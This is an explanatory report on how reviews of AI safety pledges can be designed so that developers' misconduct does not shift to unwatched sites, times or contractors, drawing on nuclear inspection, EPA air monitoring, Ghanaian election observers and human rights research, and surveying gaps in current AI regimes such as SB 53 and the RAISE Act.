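# Designing reviews of AI pledges so that misconduct does not move where reviewers are not looking

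## What reviewing an AI pledge means, and what displacement is

An AI pledge is a public promise by an AI developer or a state to build or use AI in a certain way, whether or not the law requires it to do so. A review regime is the set of rules, people and powers by which outsiders check whether the party keeps its pledge. Outsiders rarely see everything, because visits cost money, companies guard trade secrets and states guard military secrets. When reviewers watch only part of what a party does, misconduct can move to the rest, which is called displacement.

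### A company's pledge and a state's

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an early set of joint promises that leading developers made in May 2024. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a newer set, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, and is President Trump's preferred name for the technology, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The signatories promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. They also promised outside assessment and a board-level committee to read progress reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, nobody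 announced a means of enforcing it.

The companies' deadlines came in December, when the list of signatories had SpaceX in place of xAI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that the consequences of missing one, if there are any, are unknown. Stan's word, "voluntary", is therefore the better description.

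In November 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. Xi and President Biden made a similarly loose statement in 2024, when both affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings notes that the statement was not a formal agreement and that neither side made its restraint depend on the other's.

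Whether anyone could check such a promise is a separate question from whether anyone has offered to check it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) define verifiability as the extent to which states can determine whether other states are complying. They think that, with serious effort, outsiders could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years. They are much less optimistic about detailed rules for mobile AI-enabled devices in sensitive domains such as weapons, where the political obstacles are severe. The Shenzhen pledge is probably closer to the second group.

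### From declaration to penalty

A review usually has four steps: declaration, checking, finding, and publicity or penalty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has carried out reviews for long enough to provide working examples of each step.

A state first declares its nuclear material and activities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then draws up a yearly plan for that state and sends inspectors to verify the declarations, as described in its *Verification and other safeguards activities*. Analysts also compare the declarations with government documents, operators' publications and scientific literature. According to the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation*, they also use some information volunteered by other states or organisations, though this is a very small part of what the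 agency holds. Staff then evaluate whether each activity met its technical objective and list questions, inconsistencies and anomalies, which may go into a revised plan. Finally, the IAEA can report non-compliance to the UN Security Council, as it did in 1991 after uncovering a covert nuclear weapons programme in Iraq (U.S. Department of Energy, 2021).

The White House accord includes limited versions of the first three steps. Each company is to announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls, which is roughly a declaration. An auditor does the checking, and a committee of the company's own board considers whether the company has complied, so the finding is partly self-review. The accord doesn't include the fourth step. For the Shenzhen pledge, neither government has described even the first step.

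### Correctness and completeness

Reviewers check a declaration for correctness, meaning that what the party declared is accurate, and for completeness, meaning that the party declared everything it should have. A developer that owns four data centres might report accurately on three of them and leave out the fourth. Its declaration is then correct but incomplete, and even a careful auditor who visits only the three declared sites will find nothing wrong.

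Nuclear inspectors historically began by checking whether a state's first report was correct. According to an IAEA account, nobody can deal effectively with completeness without a high level of cooperation from the state, which a cheating state has every reason to withhold. After the discovery in Iraq, the agency's governing board reaffirmed in 1995 that the standard inspection agreements should serve to verify both correctness and completeness. Lawyers have argued keenly over whether the agency has that authority, and some states still occasionally challenge it, but practice since the early 1990s has favoured the broad reading. The IAEA (2013) says it has "both the right and the obligation" to verify both.

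Displacement mainly undermines the completeness of a review. It works best against a reviewer who is very good at checking what the party chose to show.

### Displacement and its five kinds

Most of the vocabulary for displacement comes from research on crime. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* describes displacement as the relocation of crime caused by efforts to prevent it, and distinguishes changes of place, time, target, tactic and offence. A slightly different division is more useful for AI pledges, because companies have contractors and affiliates and a reviewer's powers usually stop at a border.

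A hypothetical developer has pledged to run safety tests on every large model before training goes past a certain point, but it wants to skip them. For each kind of displacement, the table gives one way it could do so.

| Misconduct moves to another | What the developer does | Nearest term in crime research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| place | trains the model at a data centre that the auditors do not visit | spatial |
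| time | waits until the auditors leave, then starts the run | temporal |
| method | splits one large run into several that each fall below the size auditors look for | tactical |
| organisation | pays a contractor to train the model | none |
| country | rents chips abroad, where the auditors have no right of entry | spatial |

The table has no separate rows for changes of target or offence. For a reviewer, a developer that neglects an unwatched model instead of a watched one has changed place, and one that commits a different kind of breach has changed method.

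The organisation row covers displacement but not what criminologists call "replacement", when new offenders take over from those who were arrested or gave up. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing keeps the term "displacement" for changes that offenders make so that they can go on offending. Hiring the contractor in the table counts as displacement, because the developer is still behind the work and still gets the model. If a rival firm sees a gap in the market and fills it unprompted, that is replacement. The harm to the public may be the same in both cases, but the remedy differs. A review regime can make a developer answer for its contractors, whereas a rival has to make its own pledge. Nuclear agreements already use the kind of wording needed to cover contractors. They apply to material in activities within a state's territory, "under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control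 anywhere".

Displacement is not inevitable. Conduct can also improve in places or at times that the reviewers did not target, the opposite effect, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. A 2008 review by Guerette and Bowers, summarised by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, found displacement in 26% of the instances where evaluators had looked for it and diffusion in 27%.

### Deterrence

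Deterrence is a fall in total misconduct that occurs because the expected penalty outweighs the gain. The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty. The same review can produce deterrence in one place and displacement overall.

Suppose that skipping a safety test saves a developer $10 million and that the fine is $50 million. At a site where auditors would catch the breach 40% of the time, the expected penalty is $20 million, so the developer runs the test. At a site where they would catch it 5% of the time, the expected penalty is $2.5 million, and skipping the test still gains the developer $7.5 million on average. If moving the work costs less than that, a profit-minded developer moves it, and reviewers at the first site record a success even though the test is skipped at the second.

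Any of three changes would deter the misconduct instead of displacing it: a better chance of detection at the second site, a higher cost of moving, or a fine above $200 million, at which point even a 5% risk outweighs the saving. Where a pledge carries no penalty, as with the White House accord so far, a company that breaks it risks little besides embarrassment.

Telling the two apart requires counting misconduct both where reviewers look and where they don't. If misconduct falls by 100 cases where reviewers look and rises by 50 elsewhere, the net fall is 50, and the review has done some good. Car theft in Britain shows a worse outcome. After 1970, all new cars sold there had to have steering column locks, and new cars fell from 20.9% of stolen cars in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973. The overall rate of car theft stayed roughly constant because thieves turned to older cars. The Center for Problem-Oriented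 Policing's *Examine displacement to other targets, tactics and crime types* describes this as one of the few documented cases in which displacement wiped out most of the gains, at least in the short run.

Counting violations can also mislead, because some do more harm than others. Criminologists call displacement "benign" when the crime that moves does less harm than before and "malign" when it does more. If a review prevents ten late safety reports but leads a developer to put one untested model into use where reviewers are not looking, the number of violations falls, but the public may well be worse off.

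### Concealment at a watched site

A party can also hide misconduct without moving it elsewhere. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, to confirm that none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari present this as a model of what inspection once meant in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* Smuggling a missile past those inspectors in a disguised truck would have been concealment, whereas building it at a factory with no inspectors at the gate would have been displacement.

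Concealment and displacement call for different spending. Better instruments, more thorough searches and more skilled auditors help against concealment, but they do nothing about misconduct that has moved to the other factory and may even make moving it there more attractive.

### Lawful substitution

Sometimes a party shifts to conduct the pledge never covered, which breaks no promise even if the harm continues. The clearest example is the 1963 nuclear test ban.

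The Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allowed underground tests unless they spread debris beyond the testing state's territory, as the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)* explains. Verification had been the hardest issue, so the negotiators left out underground tests to avoid the need for on-site inspections, which worried the Soviet leadership. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* records that the final talks then took only 12 days.

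Nuclear testing moved underground after the 1963 treaty. EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* reports that testing increased, and the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, writes that the treaty made underground tests routine. The United Nations says 75% of all Cold War test explosions were underground, but that figure includes the years before 1963, so it alone cannot show when the shift happened.

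The line between substitution and breach was not always clear. Some American and Soviet underground tests vented radioactive gases and particles that crossed borders, which the treaty arguably forbade. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that both countries nonetheless escaped public criticism for these possible breaches.

The treaty succeeded as a public health measure because it ended atmospheric testing by the superpowers, although France and China did not join and carried on. It did not slow the arms race. Whether it worked therefore depends on which harm one counts, and reviewers of an AI pledge likewise have to settle what the pledge is meant to prevent before they can say whether the harm has fallen or moved. Even an inspector with unlimited access could not have reported a fully contained underground test as a violation, because the treaty allowed it.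 Preventing this kind of lawful substitution depends on the wording of the pledge. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed, extends the developers' promise of shutdown mechanisms to training and internal use, which a promise about released products alone would not have covered.

### The bodies with experience, and the test for their remedies

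Three international bodies have had to deal with parties that hide their worst conduct. The UN Human Rights Council, which has 47 member states, reviews countries' human rights records and appoints independent investigators. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 inspectors to enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention.

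Their experience, and that of the states and campaigners around them, suggests several remedies that might carry over to AI:

- checking inputs, meaning what an activity needs, such as chips, electricity, money or skilled staff, as well as outcomes, meaning results a reviewer can measure, such as test scores or counts of incidents;
- keeping records of equipment and staff, so that a missing chip or a reassigned team raises a question;
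- giving reviewers a broad mandate, which is the written statement of what they may examine and report on;
- inspecting at short notice, including at sites the party never declared;
- protecting insiders who report what they have seen.

The test for each remedy is whether it lowers total misconduct or only moves it again. This test is demanding because the total includes undetected misconduct. A rise in reported breaches after a new remedy may mean more misconduct or only better detection. AI inspectors also face a difficulty that chemical inspectors mostly avoid. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, while one cluster of AI chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Finding sarin is therefore enough to show a violation, but an inspector who finds an undeclared cluster still has to work out what it was for.

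## How partial scrutiny moves misconduct

Suppose an AI developer is behind schedule and can catch up by skipping either of two safety tests it has pledged to run. Skipping test A would save $10 million, and skipping test B would save $8 million.

### Two shortcuts and one fine

On average, a developer's net gain from a shortcut is g − pF, where g is the saving, p is the chance that reviewers catch the developer, and F is the fine. Suppose skipping test A saves $10 million, skipping test B saves $8 million, the fine is $20 million, and reviewers have a 10% chance of catching either shortcut. Skipping test A then nets $8 million on average (10 − 0.1 × 20) and skipping test B nets $6 million, so the developer skips test A.

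Reviewers now notice that developers tend to skip test A, and they concentrate on it until they would catch 60% of cases. Skipping test A then loses the developer $2 million on average, while skipping test B still nets $6 million, so the developer runs test A and skips test B instead. Compliance with test A looks excellent. The reviewers are six times as likely as before to catch anyone skipping test A, but they have only cut the developer's gain from $8 million to $6 million.

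To deter both shortcuts, reviewers need pF to be at least as large as g for each of them, so p has to be at least g/F. With a fine of $20 million, that means a detection chance of 0.5 for test A and 0.4 for test B, a total of 0.9. If the fine rises to $30 million, chances of about 0.33 and 0.27 are enough, and the total falls to 0.6. (At exactly these values the developer is indifferent, so in practice reviewers would want slightly more.)

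| Fine ($ million) | Chance of detection, A | Chance of detection, B | Net gain from A ($ million) | Net gain from B ($ million) | Test the developer skips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +8 | +6 | A |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −2 | +6 | B |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.4 | +4 | 0 | A |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | neither |
| 30 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −8 | +5 | B |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | neither |

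A bigger fine can still fail to deter misconduct if reviewers divide their attention badly. With a $30 million fine, detection chances of 0.6 and 0.1 add up to 0.7, which is more than deterrence requires, but the developer still skips test B. The total required also grows with the number of shortcuts, since it equals the sum of their gains divided by the fine. With a $20 million fine, a third shortcut worth $6 million would raise it from 0.9 to 1.2. No amount of checking deters a shortcut worth more than the fine, because the chance of detection cannot exceed 1.

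Reviewers who lack the resources to deter both shortcuts can still influence which one the developer takes. Suppose that skipping test A does $5 million of harm to the public, skipping test B does $50 million, and reviewers have a total scrutiny of 0.7 to divide between the tests. If they put 0.6 on test A, the developer skips test B. If they instead put 0.4 on test B and 0.3 on test A, the developer goes back to skipping test A, and the harm is a tenth as large.

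All of this assumes that the developer wants to skip only one test. If it had been skipping both, closer scrutiny of test A would stop it from skipping that test, but it would still skip test B as before, so misconduct would fall without moving. Misconduct moves only if the shortcuts are substitutes, meaning that losing one makes the other more attractive.

### Employees with several tasks, and inspectors with one visit

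In a 1991 paper, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a similar problem with employees who have several tasks. An employer can measure some of the tasks easily and others hardly at all. If the tasks compete for the employee's time and attention, a bigger reward for the measurable ones draws effort away from the rest. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores spends less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to pay a fixed wage with no bonus.

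Holmström and Milgrom studied pay, so their result applies to review regimes only by analogy, but it is a reason to be wary of strict checks on whatever is easy to check. A developer with a fixed number of safety staff may put all of them on the tests an auditor will read. Holmström and Milgrom also considered giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, so that a bonus for one doesn't draw effort away from the other. This might help inside an AI company, though the same managers would still decide how many people each team gets.

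In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the employer sets the terms and the employee responds. In an inspection game, which mathematicians developed in the 1960s with arms control in mind, each side tries to outguess the other. In an example with the same gains and $20 million fine as before, the two shortcuts are at different sites and the reviewers can make only one visit, which always uncovers a violation at the site they choose. If the developer knows that the reviewers will visit site A, it cheats at site B and keeps the full $8 million. If the reviewers instead choose at random, visiting site A with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6 and site B otherwise, cheating doesn't pay at either site.

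The reviewers make one visit in both cases. They can publish the odds, provided they keep the actual choice secret. But once the developer behaves, the visit looks like a waste of money, and if reviewers start to skip visits, the developer has a reason to cheat again. The threat of a visit therefore deters cheating only if reviewers keep visiting even when they expect to find nothing.

### Air pollution on unmonitored days

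Air monitoring in the United States comes close to a real test of publishing a monitoring schedule in advance. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits fine particles, or soot, and areas that exceed the limits face costly controls. Monitoring a site every day costs about twice as much as monitoring it every sixth day, so the EPA has let many sites monitor only every sixth day. Until recently, it also posted each year's monitoring calendar on its website in advance.

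*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to estimate pollution on days when ground monitors were off. In the areas around 1,193 sites that were monitored once every six days, particle levels were on average 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, roughly the difference between weekdays and weekends.

A gap that small could easily be an accident, so Zou's further checks matter as much as the estimate itself. There was no gap around monitors that ran every day, or around some 800 monitors that followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When 490 six-day sites closed, the gap around them disappeared. The gap was also largest when the stakes were highest, at more than 7% after a month in which a county's soot had exceeded the annual limit. It was close to zero when the air had recently been clean.

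However, the pollution does not seem to have moved to other days. After a site closed, pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored and barely changed on the rest, so somebody had been cutting emissions on monitored days without raising them on other days. Total pollution was probably slightly lower than it would have been with no monitor at all. But the readings were misleading, because a county could appear to meet the limit when only the monitored day, one in six, was unusually clean.

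Zou suspects that local governments contributed to this. The EPA judges areas rather than individual factories, and local agencies have last month's readings, which factories usually don't. Those agencies also issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy when the air is bad. Across 6,232 warnings, officials were about 10% more likely to start one on a monitored day. That is only about 100 extra warnings, so they can be at most part of the explanation.

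The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) repeated the exercise with newer data. Between 2014 and 2020, soot was about 4% higher when daily monitors were off and about 9% higher when monitors on a one-in-three-day schedule were off. The result for monitors on a one-in-six-day schedule was inconclusive. Air was dirtier on days without monitoring at 151 of 423 intermittent sites (36%) and at 22 of 609 daily ones. At 31 of these 173 sites, the gap was large enough to put the area over the legal limit.

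This doesn't fit neatly with Zou's results, which showed a gap at six-day sites and no significant gap at three-day sites. The two analyses cover different years and use different measures. Zou used satellite readings with little processing, while the inspector general used estimates that combine satellite data with readings from the ground monitors. Relying heavily on the exact figures from either would be unwise. The inspector general's analysis also did not point to deliberate wrongdoing at any particular site, and at some sites the air was cleaner when the monitor was off. An earlier EPA analysis, from 2022, found that the network as a whole was no more likely to miss data on high-pollution days, although 79 of 1,343 soot monitors were.

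The inspector general recommended that the EPA restrict the calendar to state, local and tribal monitoring agencies and their laboratories, and that it regularly use satellite and similar data to look for sites where the air gets worse when the monitor is off. The EPA accepted both recommendations. Paul Bergstrand, an assistant inspector general, said in Federal News Network's *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* (2026) that the EPA had already withheld the 2025 calendar and had agreed to keep doing so.

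The regular screening is probably the more useful of the two. Local agencies still receive the calendar, and Zou's evidence on warnings implicates those agencies. The calendar also can't explain the 4% gap at daily monitors, which have no scheduled days off. The inspector general was concerned that an agency expecting bad air could schedule maintenance on a daily monitor for that day, since the rules allow some missing data. Satellite data would cover that day regardless of why the monitor's data were missing.

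### Election observers in Ghana

Air pollution comes from many sources, so it is hard to say who intended what. Ghana's two main parties, by contrast, have organisers and chains of command. Two experiments there come closest to measuring the displacement of misconduct directly, because the researchers chose at random where observers would go.

Before the 2008 election, Ghana's electoral commission expected to register about 800,000 new voters. It registered nearly 2 million, so the provisional register had more names than the country was thought to have adults. Some of the excess came from people who had lost their voter cards and signed up again. But a party can also use false names to have its supporters vote more than once.

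For *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?* (2012), Ichino and Schündeln worked with a coalition of Ghanaian civic groups that sends out election observers. During the 13-day registration period, observers visited about a quarter of the electoral areas in each of 13 constituencies. Another 26 constituencies served as a comparison. The study covered 868 electoral areas in all.

Ichino and Schündeln found a clear effect of observers only when they accounted for whether neighbouring areas had observers too; a simple comparison of areas with and without observers showed none. Within a constituency that had observers, the number of registered voters grew by 3.5 percentage points less in an observed area than in an unobserved one, when average growth since 2004 was about 26%. But each observed neighbour within 5 kilometres raised an area's growth by 2.7 points. Party agents, who often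 brought supporters in vans and buses to register, had apparently driven on to the next registration centre.

Only some of the registrations moved. Registration growth was also 4.1 points lower across constituencies that had any observers, though that estimate is only weakly significant. Each observed neighbour added 2.7 points to an unobserved area's growth, so an area with one such neighbour still grew by 1.4 points less than an area in a constituency with no observers, and an area with two would have grown by 1.3 points more. Ichino and Schündeln estimate that the observers prevented about 4,600 registrations in the 13 constituencies, after allowing for those that moved.

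The study counted all registrations, not just false ones, so the observers might only have made officials work more slowly. Ichino and Schündeln think this unlikely. In a later survey, officials reported asking for identification about as often in areas that observers had visited as in areas that they hadn't. Slower work also would not explain the extra growth in registrations in neighboring areas.

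Asunka, Brierley and colleagues (2016), in *Electoral Fraud or Violence*, ran a larger experiment on election day in 2012. They sampled 2,310 polling stations in 60 constituencies and assigned observers to more than 1,000 of them. Observers covered 30%, 50% or 80% of the sampled stations, depending on the constituency, and each observer stayed at one station from the opening of the polls to the end of the count. Varying the coverage makes it possible to detect movement, because if misconduct moves, it should increase at unobserved stations as observers cover more of the stations around them.

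The observers reduced misconduct at the stations they watched. Intimidation during voting was 7 percentage points less common there than at unobserved stations, and turnout was 4.5 points lower. The lower turnout suggests fewer fraudulent votes, because a randomly placed observer should not affect how many people genuinely vote, and about 4% of stations recorded more votes than they had registered voters.

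In closely fought constituencies, violence moved to unobserved stations. Compared with places where observers covered 30% of the sample, intimidation at unobserved stations was 24.3 points more common where they covered half and 9.8 points more common where they covered 80%. Both differences are statistically significant. The smaller increase at 80% is odd, because parties had the fewest unobserved stations left to use there. With so few of these stations, the direction of the effect is probably more reliable than its size.

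The evidence that fraud moved is only suggestive. In party strongholds, suspiciously high turnout was 2.4 percentage points more common at unobserved stations when observer density was highest than when it was lowest, but the estimate is statistically weak. Hanson's *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana* uses different measures of fraud from the same experiment and describes the movement within strongholds as very large. The 2016 article's more cautious interpretation seems right.

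Asunka and colleagues also compared total misconduct across whole constituencies, which is necessary to distinguish deterrence from displacement. Overall, constituencies with more observers had less fraud and less intimidation. In closely fought constituencies, however, more observers reduced fraud but left total intimidation unchanged. The observers there protected voters at some stations at the expense of voters at others. In strongholds, more observers greatly reduced intimidation but had little effect on fraud.

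Every constituency had some observers because the coalition's mission required it, so even the baseline may include some displaced misconduct. If it does, the experiment understates how much misconduct moved.

### Governments that change their methods

Ghana's parties mostly moved the same misconduct to other places. A government criticized for one abuse may also switch to a different one, but the evidence for this is weaker because researchers cannot assign international criticism at random.

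*Sticks and Stones* (Hafner-Burton, 2008) studied 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 to see what governments did in the year after public criticism by the campaign group Amnesty International, two Western news magazines or the UN Commission on Human Rights. It measured both political terror (killing, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment) and abuses of political rights, such as manipulated elections.

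Governments rarely reduced terror after criticism and sometimes increased it. On scales from 0 to 2, each additional source of criticism was associated with small increases of 0.047 points in torture and 0.029 points in disappearances. Abuses of political rights tended to fall, as they would if governments were replacing them with terror. But in the main results, neither that fall nor most of the links between criticism and overall terror were statistically significant. The evidence of replacement is clearer in some additional tests, including those for the Americas and Asia, which used a smaller sample of countries.

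Hafner-Burton offers two explanations. Some leaders may want to reform but find it easier to hold an election than to control their police or local armed groups. Others may make a concession and use terror to offset it. General Sani Abacha's government in Nigeria held local elections in the 1990s, partly in response to foreign pressure, and terrorised citizens to keep them from the polls. Only this deliberate offsetting is displacement, and the statistics cannot distinguish it from a lack of control. Hafner-Burton is also cautious about cause and effect, since a government might have used even more terror if nobody had criticised it.

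DeMeritt and Conrad (2019) looked for the swap more directly by matching UN criticism to the kind of abuse it concerned. When the UN Human Rights Council or its predecessor condemned a government for one kind of physical abuse, that abuse tended to decrease while others increased. They argue that criticism gives a government more reason to avoid the named abuse but no more reason to avoid the others, much as closer scrutiny of test A left the developer free to skip test B.

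They treat the result as a correlation. The UN tends to criticise governments whose records are getting worse, and it seldom singles out one abuse. Of all the cases in which it criticised a country for some physical abuse in a given year, only 17% involved a single kind, so clean examples are scarce. The underlying data also come from human rights reports, which makes it hard to separate a rise in abuse from a rise in reporting. (Some governments also retaliate against the people who complained, which is a separate danger.)

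### Scrutiny that reduced misconduct elsewhere too

In several cases, scrutiny also improved conduct in places without observers. Intimidation at unobserved polling stations in Ghana's party strongholds fell by 11 to 12 percentage points as observers became more common. In closely fought constituencies, turnout at unobserved stations was 6 to 7 points lower, which would mean less fraud, but this result is not statistically significant. Asunka and colleagues also cite a study of Russian parliamentary elections by Enikolopov and colleagues, who found that observers deterred fraud at stations they were not monitoring.

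OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming campaigns as a human rights tool* argues that studies of public criticism look for its effect too late, after the government has already decided to put up with it. The article considers it more important how many governments hold back because they know that journalists and human rights groups would find out. Its example is the 1994 Zapatista uprising in Mexico, when the army had the rebels surrounded but the government chose to negotiate while the world's press watched.

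To test this idea, the researcher measured how much human rights monitoring took place in each country from 1976 to 2017, separately from how much criticism followed. In many countries, monitoring cut the chance of new abuses by 30%. Criticism itself had no effect. Torture that leaves scars and "stealth" torture, which perpetrators design to go undetected, were both about 60% less common at very high levels of monitoring than at very low ones. If monitoring had merely pushed torturers towards methods that leave no marks, stealth torture should have increased.

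This is good evidence against a simple swap of methods, but it is not conclusive, because governments that tolerate a lot of monitoring may already be less inclined to torture. However, more monitoring should also uncover more abuse, which would tend to hide a real decline rather than create a false one.

The finding may be compatible with DeMeritt and Conrad's. A dense network of journalists and human rights groups raises the chance of detection for every kind of abuse, whereas a UN resolution against torture makes torture in particular less attractive. In the two-shortcut model, only the equivalent of the resolution leaves the developer an easy alternative. This is an interpretation that neither study tested.

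### Conditions that favour movement

Predictable checks are the clearest of these conditions. A published calendar is the most obvious way to make a check predictable, but there are others. In 2017, Texas officials gave a company readings from a nearby air monitor at five-minute intervals. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General, a news organisation alleged that the company used them to adjust its emissions and lower the monitor's readings. Oklahoma had given one of the company's plants similar access and withdrew it after receiving the same kind of allegation.

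Surprise visits alone do not stop misconduct from moving. In 2008, Ghana's observers arrived at registration centres unannounced, and registrations moved anyway. In 2012, as Hanson notes, the public learned which polling stations had observers only when the polls opened. But the observers wore official T-shirts and caps, and party activists could share their locations by mobile phone. Each observer stayed at one station all day, so activists who knew where the observers were could expect the other stations to remain unobserved until the votes were counted.

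Whether misconduct moves also depends on how easily it can be shifted to another place or time. In the 2008 experiment, the effect on neighbouring areas was stronger at shorter distances, as one would expect if party agents had to pay for fuel. Zou found that counties with many wood-product manufacturers were especially likely to have large pollution gaps. These factories often run below full capacity, so they can put off a day's work more easily than a power station can. Industry representatives told the EPA that it isn't economical for plants to plan production around the monitors, which may well be true for many plants.

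Well-organised violators can move more easily because somebody has to learn where the reviewers are and tell the others where to go. Ghana's parties have organisers for individual polling stations, small groups of stations and whole constituencies. In their strongholds they can also expect sympathetic officials at most stations, which is why Asunka and colleagues predicted that fraud would move there. Intimidation requires less organisation. A few hired thugs, known in Ghana as "macho men", can go to any station without an observer and don't need the officials' help. Weak organisation may therefore mainly affect which kind of misconduct moves, rather than whether any does.

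An AI company is probably better organised than either Ghanaian party to move misconduct away from reviewers. A small group of managers can decide which data centre runs a job, which tests come first and which work goes to a contractor, and can change those decisions in an afternoon. The burden of moving misconduct will vary more. Splitting a large training run between sites may slow it down considerably, while skipping a different safety test takes almost no effort.

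## Where present AI pledges leave room to move

Managers can move work out of reviewers' sight only if the review regime has gaps. As of December 2026, six sets of promises and rules have the most influence on what outsiders watch at the leading AI developers, and each has different gaps.

### Six regimes and what reviewers may see

In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute puts the later total at 20. Each company writes its own framework, which describes how it will test its models for severe dangers and what it will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes frameworks from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

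These documents then served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice, which developers of general-purpose models can follow to meet their duties under the EU AI Act. The newest regime is a US framework for giving federal agencies access to models before release.

| Regime | What triggers a check | Who checks | What they may see |
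| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seoul commitments | no fixed event; companies assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", during training | the company, plus any outsiders it involves | what the company publishes, with more detail for trusted bodies such as its home government |
| Company frameworks | thresholds that the company sets | mainly the company's own staff | whatever the company grants |
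| EU code of practice | as a rule, training on more than 10^25 operations (basic calculations) and release in the EU | the European Commission's AI Office | the company's framework and a report on each model |
| SB 53 (California) | release of a model trained on more than 10^26 operations; a serious incident; a regular date for internal use | the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general | public reports with redactions, incident reports, confidential summaries |
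| RAISE Act (New York, from 1 January 2027) | much the same, for models with some link to New York | a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | much the same, plus a statement of who owns the company |
| US access framework | a developer's decision to take part, then a finding that the model is highly capable at hacking | the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies | the model itself, for up to 30 days before other partners get it |

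The Seoul text contains the strictest promise of the six. Signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, and the text, published by the UK government, lets companies change their approach as long as they give their reasons in public. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that the frameworks it compared set conditions for halting development. The companies mostly said that they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

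The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) turned part of this into law. It requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The requirement applies to a developer that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that the bill sets no specific standards for what companies disclose, so a developer largely writes the rules that the state enforces.

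That fine is too small to deter much by itself. A company that saves $10 million by skipping a safety test still profits even if it is certain to be caught, unless the state can count at least ten separate violations. Bad publicity would add to the cost, perhaps by a lot. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €10 billion in sales could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission was due to gain the power to impose these fines in August 2026.

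New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that it requires the same frameworks and public reports as California's law and defines catastrophic risk in the same way. Where the two laws differ, New York's is mostly stricter. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a repeat violation can carry a $3 million penalty. The new office can also write rules, which may include further reporting requirements. But neither state's law gives officials the power to inspect a data centre or test a model.

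Federal agencies can test a model, but only if the developer offers it. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a voluntary framework, with a classified benchmark for deciding which models it covers. The order's section on the framework can't be used to create a licensing requirement. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the agencies finished in time for an August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer is following the framework because they don't know what it contains.

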